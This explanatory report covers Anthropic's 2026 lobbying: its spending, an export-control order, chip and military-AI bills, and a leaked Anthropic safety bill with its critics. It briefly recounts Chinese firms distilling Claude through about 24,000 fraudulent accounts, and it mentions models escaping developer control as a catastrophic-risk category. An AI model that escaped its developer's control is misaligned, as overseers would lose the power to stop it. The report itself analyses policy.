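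Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The evidence is mixed. On 26 June another AI developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reports that OpenAI faced government delays too, so concern about advanced models extended beyond Anthropic. But the other developer said it was cooperating with a request, while Anthropic had received a binding order.

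### Whether the order explains the spending

Axios mentions the June order in its article on Anthropic's record spending but does not claim that one caused the other. Their timing alone cannot establish a link, because the order came after 72 of the quarter's 91 days had passed and the report does not break spending down by month.

For the order to explain the whole increase, Anthropic's daily spending would have had to more than double after 11 June. From January to March, it spent an average of about $17,300 a day. At that rate it would have spent about $1.25 million between 1 April and 11 June, leaving $720,000 for the last 19 days of the quarter, or about $38,000 a day. A company with its two most advanced models offline might well spend that much, but this rough calculation assumes that spending had not grown at all before the order.

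Three of the seven lobbyists were new in the January to March report, and one of them had worked for a member of Congress until January. The April to June total may therefore include a full quarter's pay for people who had worked only part of the previous quarter. Anthropic was also following many more bills.

The subjects listed in the report do little to strengthen the link. No entry mentions the order or the models it covered. The entry "Export Controls and Distillation" could include the order, but Anthropic had used the same words in April. The company was already lobbying on export controls in the spring of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). The report also doesn't list the Remote Access Security Act, the bill closest to the legal question the order raised. The contact with Commerce supports the link better, although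 Anthropic's lobbyists had also contacted that department in late 2025.

Other companies' spending also rose without such an order. Google's grew 25 percent from the previous quarter, almost the same rate as Anthropic's, according to The Next Web. Lobbyists and political experts cited by Digi.no attribute the AI industry's higher spending to a growing number of policy fights and to companies building a more permanent presence in Washington. The Next Web points to the November midterm elections and to the stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing.

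The order probably added something to the total. If Anthropic's staff tried to persuade Lutnick to lift the restrictions, the company should have counted the time they spent on it. The much larger cost of engineers' work on new safeguards would generally not count as lobbying.

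## The bills and rules named in the April to June report

Anthropic named 16 measures in its April to June report: 12 numbered bills, one bill without a number, the annual defense authorization bill, the federal budget and a Commerce Department rule. In early December 2026, three bills on chips for China had the clearest path to becoming law, because congressional leaders wanted to attach them to the defense bill.

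Listing a measure doesn't show whether Anthropic supports or opposes it. Anthropic has taken a public position on the Commerce rule and has said a lot about chips, military AI and jobs, but a company that favors limits on chip sales may still object to how a particular bill sets them. In the table, "unknown" means that Anthropic's position isn't clear from the report or from its best-known statements. Bills shown with only an introduction date may have moved since then.

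| Measure | Subject | Date introduced or later status | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R.6875) | Sales of advanced chips to China and other countries | Leaders planned to add it to the defense bill, December 2026 | Favors such limits; unknown on the bill |
| MATCH Act (H.R.8170) | Chipmaking machines for China | Same plan, but it might slip to 2027 | Favors such limits; unknown on the bill |
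| Chip Security Act (S.1705) | Tracking of exported chips | Leaders planned to add it to the defense bill, December 2026 | Favors action on smuggling; unknown on the bill |
| AI Diffusion Rule (BIS-2025-0001) | Worldwide limits on chip exports | Commerce announced its repeal in May 2025 | Supported it, with changes |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S.4656) | Autonomous weapons and duties of AI suppliers | Introduced June 2026 | Unknown |
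| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (S.4707) | Testing and human oversight of military AI | A Senate committee put similar text in the defense bill, June 2026 | Unknown |
| Defense authorization, fiscal 2027 | Annual military policy | Final text due in December 2026 | Unknown |
| Intelligence authorization, fiscal 2027 (S.4615) | Annual policy for intelligence agencies | Introduced by early June 2026 | Unknown |
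| GUARD Act (S.3062) | Chatbots and minors | Introduced October 2025 | Unknown |
| KIDS Act (H.R.7757) | Children's online safety | Introduced by April 2026 | Unknown |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S.3108) | Reporting of layoffs due to AI | Introduced November 2025 | Unknown |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act (S.4046) | A commission on the economy | Introduced by April 2026 | Unknown |
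| Workforce Transparency Act (S.4476) | Work and AI | Introduced by early June 2026 | Unknown |
| Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act (S.4728) | Infrastructure security | Introduced summer 2026 | Unknown |
| AI National Security Safeguards Act | National security | No number in the July filing | Unknown |
| Federal budget, fiscal 2027 | Money for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission | Annual process | Takes part in the program |

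### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law limits on selling China the advanced chips that companies need in large numbers to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, has long wanted to sell them to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on 18 December 2025. The stated purpose of U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6875* (2025) is to make the Commerce official in charge of export controls require a license before certain chips are exported, reexported or transferred within a country.

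According to PolicySoup's plain-language summary, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, the requirement covers buyers whose location, headquarters or ultimate owner is in a "country of concern", such as China, Cuba or Iran. Because ownership counts, it would cover a data center in Malaysia that belongs to a Chinese company.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill on 21 January 2026. Its main argument for the bill, given in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), is that Nvidia was asking to sell "millions of advanced AI chips" to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the committee links to the Chinese military. The committee also says the bill puts into law some security requirements from Commerce's rule on the H200, an older Nvidia chip.

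Senator Jim Banks of Indiana champions the version meant for the defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this version would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to stop licenses for other advanced chips, and would restrict Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centers abroad and use them over the internet.

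That last provision relates to an issue Anthropic faced in June, when Commerce treated remote use of its models as an export. But a law on remote access to chips would not settle whether Commerce can control remote access to models, because a customer who rents chips can train a model on them, while a customer of Claude only gets its answers.

The bill would affect Anthropic mainly by limiting its Chinese competitors' computing power. It could also leave more Nvidia chips for American buyers, but this benefit is probably smaller because Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the United States should not sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic therefore probably favored the bill's main aim, but the essay doesn't show what the company thought of the 18-month period or Congress's power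 to block licenses.

### The MATCH Act

China can also make its own chips if it can get the machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to keep it from getting them. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version (Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*).

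The bill's main target is deep ultraviolet lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the bill would ban exports of these machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. Commerce could no longer decide whether to restrict them.

Most of the machines come from allied countries, mainly from the Dutch company ASML, so an American ban alone would do little. The bill would therefore give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to adopt matching restrictions. If they did not, Commerce would have to extend US jurisdiction over all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill. Commerce would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export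 law to goods made abroad with American software, technology or parts. A Dutch machine could then need an American license to go to China, even if it never entered the United States.

Supporters argue that the current rules hold back American toolmakers while their foreign competitors keep selling. Baumgartner called these gaps "back doors" when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* dates the approval to 22 April and lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors. The bill was one of 15 Republican-led bills at what the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances MATCH Act* calls the largest export-control session of its kind in the history of Congress.

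The Dutch government says the bill goes too far and would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). It also objects in principle to American politicians deciding what Dutch companies may export. Considerable money is at stake, since Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. These objections have had some effect. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a strict ban would also have affected machines that Chinese factories already own.

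Anthropic lists its interest in the bill as "matters related to export controls". The company makes no chips and buys no lithography machines, so any benefit to it would be slow and indirect. Restricting chip sales affects how much computing power a Chinese AI company can buy this year, while restricting chipmaking machines affects how many chips Chinese factories can make several years from now. Amodei's essay covered both chips and chipmaking tools, but Anthropic's view of the bill's pressure on allies is unknown.

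### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and Legilist's *Chip Security Act* records that it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Its cosponsors include both Elizabeth Warren on the left and Josh Hawley on the right. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* explains that the bill would let Commerce check where exported chips are and who has them. Companies with export licenses would have to report quickly if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone had tampered with it.

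The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. That version would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, a reliable way to tell whether a buyer had diverted them. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that this is too weak. Someone who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out first, so audits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point about audits is sensible. The House text would allow surprise audits but not require them, so the strength of the system would depend on what Commerce chose to do.

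Anthropic has argued for years that chip smuggling is a serious problem. When it gave examples in 2025, including chips hidden in a fake pregnancy belly, Nvidia dismissed them as tall tales. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to install tracking software. Anthropic's public statements suggest that it supports the purpose of the Chip Security Act, though its position on the bill's methods is unknown.

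### How the three bills reached the defense bill

Congress has passed the annual defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. A July 2026 news item, reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), reported that an amendment to the Senate version would include all three chip bills. By late August, the bills were in that version. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action were urging House leaders to accept them.

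Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last that congressional leaders needed.

That may have been too optimistic about the MATCH Act. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, considered the act too broad. He said it might be left out of the defense bill and delayed until 2027 if lawmakers could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was traveling to Washington that week to argue against it.

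A similar bill, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, Faisal reports. Anthropic had lobbied on the act in 2025, and its absence from the company's 2026 reports probably reflects its defeat and the arrival of these newer bills rather than a loss of interest in the subject.

### The AI diffusion rule

The oldest measure on the list is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (file number BIS-2025-0001), a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, under the Biden administration. It is also the only measure on the list on which Anthropic has a detailed public position.

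The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States' closest allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost none. Most countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, with exceptions for trusted companies and small orders. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

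Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but asked for three changes. It wanted to let countries in the middle group obtain more chips if they had secure data centers and an agreement with the US government. It also wanted more money for enforcement and a reduction in the limit on orders that needed no license, because smugglers could split a large purchase into several small ones. Nvidia and other critics argued that broad limits would push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers.

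The Trump administration agreed with the critics. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced plans to repeal it and told officials not to enforce it.

Anthropic nonetheless listed the rule in its report for January to March 2026 and repeated the entry word for word in July. It may have been lobbying on the rule's replacement, since the rest of the entry reads "and Export Controls", or it may have copied an old line from one report to the next. The entry therefore does not prove that Anthropic was still trying to save a rule the government had abandoned a year earlier.

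### How distillation comes into the chip bills

Three of the report's entries mention distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. One entry pairs it with export controls in general, one lists it alone, and the third is for the AI OVERWATCH Act. Distillation can give a company much of the original model's ability at far lower cost.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It also argued that the campaigns were a reason for chip controls, because a company with fewer chips can do less distillation and less training of its own.

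The argument is sound but incomplete. The copying company still needs chips to train a model on the answers it collects and to run that model for its users. But distillation also lets a company get more out of the chips it has, so it is partly a way around export controls. And a ban on chip sales doesn't stop anyone from opening a fake account. Preventing that would take other measures, such as better identity checks by AI companies or penalties for companies that copy.

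It is not obvious why Anthropic tied distillation to the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose stated purpose is to require licenses for chips. The company may have used distillation as an argument for the bill, as it had in public, or it may have wanted Congress to add a provision on distillation. Its entry for the MATCH Act mentions only export controls, and its entry for the Chip Security Act refers to "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Anthropic also added a separate entry for distillation in July, which suggests that it had begun to treat distillation as a subject of its own.

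Anthropic has a commercial reason to care about this because a cheap copy of Claude would compete with the original. It has also argued that copies may lack the safeguards that stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both concerns are reasons to support the same policies, so we can't tell from the company's lobbying which mattered more.

### Gillibrand's bill on military AI

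Two Senate bills from June 2026 would set rules for military AI, the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The stricter one is the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 2 June, and the Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *S. 4656* (2026).

Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the bill's guiding idea as letting AI support human judgment in high-consequence decisions but not replace it. The bill would require the secretary of defense to designate certain uses as "high-consequence", including those in nuclear operations, lethal targeting, cyber operations and domestic surveillance.

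Before the military could use AI for one of these purposes, a Pentagon under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, would have to approve it in writing. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) says that approval would also depend on realistic operational tests. A model that helps choose targets, for example, would have to work under conditions like those in which soldiers would use it.

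According to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, the bill would bar most autonomous lethal systems. It would also require companies that build frontier models, the most capable kind, for the Pentagon to report a theft or an attempt to corrupt their data within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or dangerous behavior by a model within seven days.

Much of this overlaps with what Anthropic had asked for in its contract, which was to keep Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The bill addresses both. It would also meet the Pentagon's main objection, that a private supplier should not set limits on lawful military operations, because Congress would set those limits for every supplier.

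The match is not complete, however. The approval process would restrict domestic surveillance with AI but would not by itself prohibit it, and the officials giving approval would come from the Pentagon's leadership, which includes Emil Michael, the under secretary who made the case against Anthropic. The reporting duties could also be a burden, because models often behave oddly and a company would have to decide within a week whether a particular behavior was dangerous enough to report. While the Pentagon continues to exclude Anthropic, those duties would fall mainly on Anthropic's competitors.

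Anthropic reported lobbying on "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" in Gillibrand's bill, but the report doesn't state whether it supported the bill. Its public stance makes support plausible, though it might have welcomed the limits on weapons and still wanted to change the rules for suppliers.

### The Coons and Reed bill, and the defense bill

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both Democrats, took a more permissive approach in U.S. Congress' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which was introduced on 8 June and lists "maximizing autonomy" among its aims. Their summary, the Office of Senator Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), argues that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace and that the United States must keep up while acting safely and within the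 law.

The bill would therefore direct the Pentagon to use as much AI and autonomy as it can, subject to several conditions. The Office of Senator Coons (2026) says that people must be able to monitor autonomous systems and switch them off manually. It also says that the Pentagon must test weapons rigorously before fielding them and assess how riskier uses of AI could affect civil liberties. According to PolicyRisk's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a system's official verification would remain valid for three years. That is a long time for software whose abilities can change with every new model, although the bill also provides for monitoring.

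This bill has had more success than Gillibrand's. On 10 June, two days after Coons introduced it, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense authorization bill whose AI provisions largely follow it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text stresses human judgment and responsibility but largely endorses the Pentagon's move toward lethal autonomous weapons.

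The committee's requirement for rigorous testing fits Anthropic's argument that Claude is not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions. But the text would allow autonomous weapons that passed the tests. If it became law, the Pentagon could cite it as proof that Congress had considered autonomous weapons and chosen to permit them, which would make a supplier's refusal harder to defend politically. Anthropic had an interest in changing the text, supporting it as better than nothing, or both.

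The defense bill matters to the company in more ways than any other measure on the list. It could include the three chip bills, the rules on military AI, changes to Pentagon purchasing and the renewal of the Defense Production Act.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had each approved their versions by mid-October. The two chambers then have to agree on one text and vote on it again before it goes to the president. On 4 December, Faisal reported that leaders expected to release that text within days. Until they did, it was unclear what would happen to the committee's military AI provisions.

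The intelligence authorization bill (S.4615) does a similar job for the intelligence agencies. Congress often attaches it to the defense bill, so the two may become a single law. US intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, which gives Anthropic an interest in any rules about AI. But Anthropic's entry is too general to show which provisions it lobbied on, and its position is unknown.

### Children and chatbots

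The GUARD Act would affect the ordinary version of Claude more directly than the bills on chips and weapons. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in October 2025, after parents had testified that chatbots encouraged their children to harm themselves. It would bar minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship or other emotional relationships. Chatbots would have to remind users regularly that they are not human. Companies could face criminal fines if their chatbots solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide.

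As introduced, the bill would also require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. This is probably the most important part for Anthropic, which already limits its consumer app to adults. Asking users to confirm that they are over 18 costs little, but checking an identity document or using another reliable method costs more, drives some users away and requires someone to handle sensitive personal data. Supporters would reply that an age limit protects few children if nobody checks ages.

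The ban on companions could also matter, because some people use general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Whether a product like Claude counts as a companion would depend on how regulators and courts interpret the word "designed".

The KIDS Act is a House bill that Anthropic described only as a "Kids Online Safety Package" in its January to March report. In July the company added a more specific interest, "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", but didn't identify the provisions. Its position on both children's bills is unknown.

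### Jobs and the economy

Hawley also introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on how AI had affected their workforce, including layoffs and jobs they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results.

The main difficulty is deciding when AI caused a job loss. A company that lays off 200 people after a bad year and gives some of their work to a chatbot could reasonably attribute all 200 job losses to AI, or none. Companies might also overstate AI's role to impress investors or understate it to avoid criticism. The reports would still give the government information that ordinary employment surveys don't collect.

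Anthropic has been unusually outspoken about AI's effect on jobs for a company that sells the technology. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and the company publishes its own data on how people use Claude at work. Supporting better official statistics would be consistent with this record. But the bill could also lead to quarterly headlines about jobs lost to products like Claude, and Anthropic's position on it is unknown.

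The Economy of the Future Commission Act, as its name indicates, concerns a commission, which can study a problem and recommend policies. Congress would need to pass further laws to carry out those recommendations, so the bill is much milder than a reporting duty. The third bill on work, the Workforce Transparency Act, was new in the April to June report. Anthropic listed all three bills on its labor page with the same vague reference to provisions on AI.

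### Infrastructure security and the Genesis Mission

The Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act (S.4728) has a higher number than the Coons and Reed bill, so its sponsor introduced it no earlier than 8 June. Anthropic therefore had at most about three weeks to lobby on the introduced bill that quarter, though it could have worked on a draft before then. The bill's subject is close to Anthropic's business, since its Mythos model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

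The AI National Security Safeguards Act is the hardest entry to interpret, because the report lists it without a bill number. Its sponsors may not have introduced it by the time Anthropic filed, or the company may have left the number out. Anthropic listed it on the defense page and both technology pages. The title could fit a bill on chip exports, the security of AI companies or tests for dangerous abilities, so it doesn't show what the company wanted. Nothing in the report connects the act with the Anthropic draft bill that became public in October.

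The budget entry is easier to explain. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI. Anthropic was one of two dozen organizations that signed agreements in December to take part. Larger budgets could mean more work for the company and more researchers using Claude, so it probably wanted the program funded. It had another reason to lobby in 2026, because Trump's February order to stop using its technology had put its work with civilian agencies in doubt.

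### No general bill on testing frontier models

The report lists no bill that would require all developers of frontier models to test them or obtain a license, with the possible exception of the AI National Security Safeguards Act. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced one such bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025 to create a mandatory testing program at the Energy Department. Of the bills Anthropic listed, Gillibrand's comes closest to such a requirement, but its duties apply only to companies that supply the Pentagon. The report also lists no bill to override state AI laws, although Anthropic had publicly opposed that idea.

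These subjects could fall under two general entries, "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and "Oversight". In 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would make the largest developers publish their safety plans, and it endorsed a California law with similar requirements. Its lobbyists have probably raised these ideas in Washington at some point.

The bill number may be missing simply because nobody had introduced the bill yet, since a company can discuss a proposal with congressional staff long before that happens. Still, the report is most specific about chips, weapons and children, and least specific about the regulation of companies like Anthropic.

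## July to December 2026: the next report and the leaked bill

Anthropic's report for July to September 2026 was due on 20 October. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company was circulating in Congress. The draft showed in detail how Anthropic wanted the government to regulate companies like itself. Its lobbying reports had been vaguest on this subject.

### The July to September report

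POGO reviewed the new filings on 21 October and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. That total doesn't show how much Anthropic spent, or whether its spending rose or fell. The increase implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million from April to June, but they reported a combined total of only about $4.4 million for those months. POGO may have added outside firms' fees, which would count some money twice.

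This leaves open how much Anthropic's spending changed from $1.97 million and whether its list of bills and offices changed. Anthropic reported $1.01 million for July to September 2025, so it would have needed to spend about $2.02 million to double its year-earlier total again.

The July to September report is a useful test of how much the June export-control order contributed to Anthropic's record spending in the spring, because the order ended on 30 June. If spending stayed near $2 million, the order was probably not the main reason for the spring increase, whereas a sharp fall would suggest that it was.

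This was also the first report that could list the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress, by bill number. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill in July. Anthropic may have discussed the draft with their staff in June, but its second-quarter report does not name it.

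### Antitrust as a lobbying subject

The day after the filing deadline, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI labs were also talking to Washington about antitrust, the law on monopolies and on agreements between competitors. That does not establish whether Anthropic raised the subject or, if it did, what it asked for. Anthropic's April to June report has no antitrust entry.

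Antitrust shares the issue code LBR with labor and workplace issues. Anthropic used LBR in its April to June report for three bills on jobs and a general entry on the workforce. A count based on codes alone would have included Anthropic among the companies lobbying on antitrust, although it had listed nothing on the subject.

The subject is also broad. One company might want permission to share safety information with its competitors, and another might want regulators to investigate a rival.

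### The political setting

Warnings from AI companies' staff had drawn attention to the industry that fall. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October the person who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also quit. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills introduced in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm.

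President Trump's language on AI also changed, though his policy changed less. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But later that month he told foreign leaders that his administration opposed robust regulation.

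In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists three vice chairs, two of whom were already in conflict with Anthropic. One is Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who argued for designating the company a supply-chain risk. The other is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which that month subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on recent security incidents as part of a consumer protection investigation.

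### What the leaked bill would do

Anthropic's draft would require independent evaluators to check AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risks. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours.

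The department could not then block the model on its own authority. It would first have to satisfy several conditions, described by Stanciuc and, for the court's role, by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*:

1. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
2. It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
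3. It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
4. Commerce must petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator has found.
5. The court must decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public.

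No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same thresholds for damage and casualties.

The figures come from California's AI laws. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, uses them to help define the catastrophic risks that a company has to plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for requiring a safety plan may be too high for preventing a disaster, because planning for an unlikely event takes little effort and there are ways to respond to a smaller danger other than blocking a product.

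The requirement that a risk be imminent could be harder still to meet. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. The developer could argue that the danger is serious but not imminent. If the court agreed, Commerce would have to wait for better evidence, and by then people might already be using the model. If anyone could download it, a later order would do little good because copies would already be in circulation. A court could instead read "imminent" as describing the model's release, which would make Commerce's power much more useful.

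The draft would also override, or "preempt", some state laws, including the frontier AI laws SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. States would lose their own rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but could keep their laws on child safety and civil rights.

Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 and opposed a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI. That proposal would have removed state rules without replacing them, whereas the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Anthropic could therefore support the draft without contradicting itself if the federal rules were strong enough to justify giving up the state ones, but its critics argued that they were not.

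### How the draft compares with the FRONTIER Act

Both proposals rely on outside evaluators and would preempt state laws on frontier AI. They differ mainly in how much control they give the government over the evaluators and over dangerous models. The comparison below is based on Hashim's account.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of AI companies | Required | Required |
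| Standards or licenses for evaluators | Yes | No; evaluators certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Preempted | Preempted |
| State child-safety laws | Kept | Kept |
| State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No specific ban | Banned |
| Company security, loss of containment, automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Hashim gives Anthropic credit for the last row. The draft has good rules on security at AI companies, and it covers models that escape their developers' control and the risks of AI doing AI research. He considers these gains much smaller than the losses elsewhere.

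Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that without licensing requirements, evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. The ban on payments tied to results would not prevent this, because a company could pay an evaluator in full after a critical report and hire a more lenient one next time. Evaluators would know this. Some might still be strict to protect their reputations, especially if customers or insurers read their reports, but the draft would leave audit quality largely to the market.

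Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects most strongly to the rules on blocking models and said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He points out that the draft would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from allowing it. A judge would presumably hear about the second harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove a catastrophic risk to bring the case. Even so, lawmakers could easily add a requirement to consider it.

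Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one on catastrophic-risk grounds. The draft would give Commerce an explicit but narrow route to a federal court, which the White House's voluntary approach does not provide. Whether the government would gain or lose power overall depends on how much courts could have done under existing state law, which is largely untested for frontier models.

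Another objection is that, under the bill, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would require another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argues that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Anthropic's own forecasts strengthen this objection. Its cofounder Jack Clark recently said full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, might arrive in 2027. A company that expects such rapid change has little reason to think rules written in 2026 will still be adequate a few years later.

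### Why Anthropic might want a court involved

Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone.

The events of 2026 gave the company good reason for that fear. No judge reviewed Commerce's June order before it took effect, and the California court later found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. An official who dislikes a company could also use a general power to block models to retaliate against it, and a court hearing is an established protection against that. It's unclear whether the draft would also have limited the export-control powers that Commerce used in June.

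But the draft goes further than the concern about political abuse requires. Congress could let Commerce stop a model for a few days and require a judge to approve any longer ban. It could also tell the court to give some weight to the findings of qualified evaluators. Either change would keep judicial review while giving the government a better chance of acting in time. The concern also does not explain why the draft lacks standards for evaluators, since Congress could write those standards itself and leave officials little discretion.

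Anthropic's draft would impose new duties on the company itself, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, oversimplified when he told POGO that all the money in the debate is on the side of "no regulation, no accountability". Hashim, Bullock and Calvin made the more precise criticism that Anthropic was asking for regulation, but a weaker version than the one already before Congress.

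### Anthropic's promise to revise the text

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive within days. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other objections. Cimino also signed the company's April to June lobbying report, which lists him as one of its seven lobbyists.

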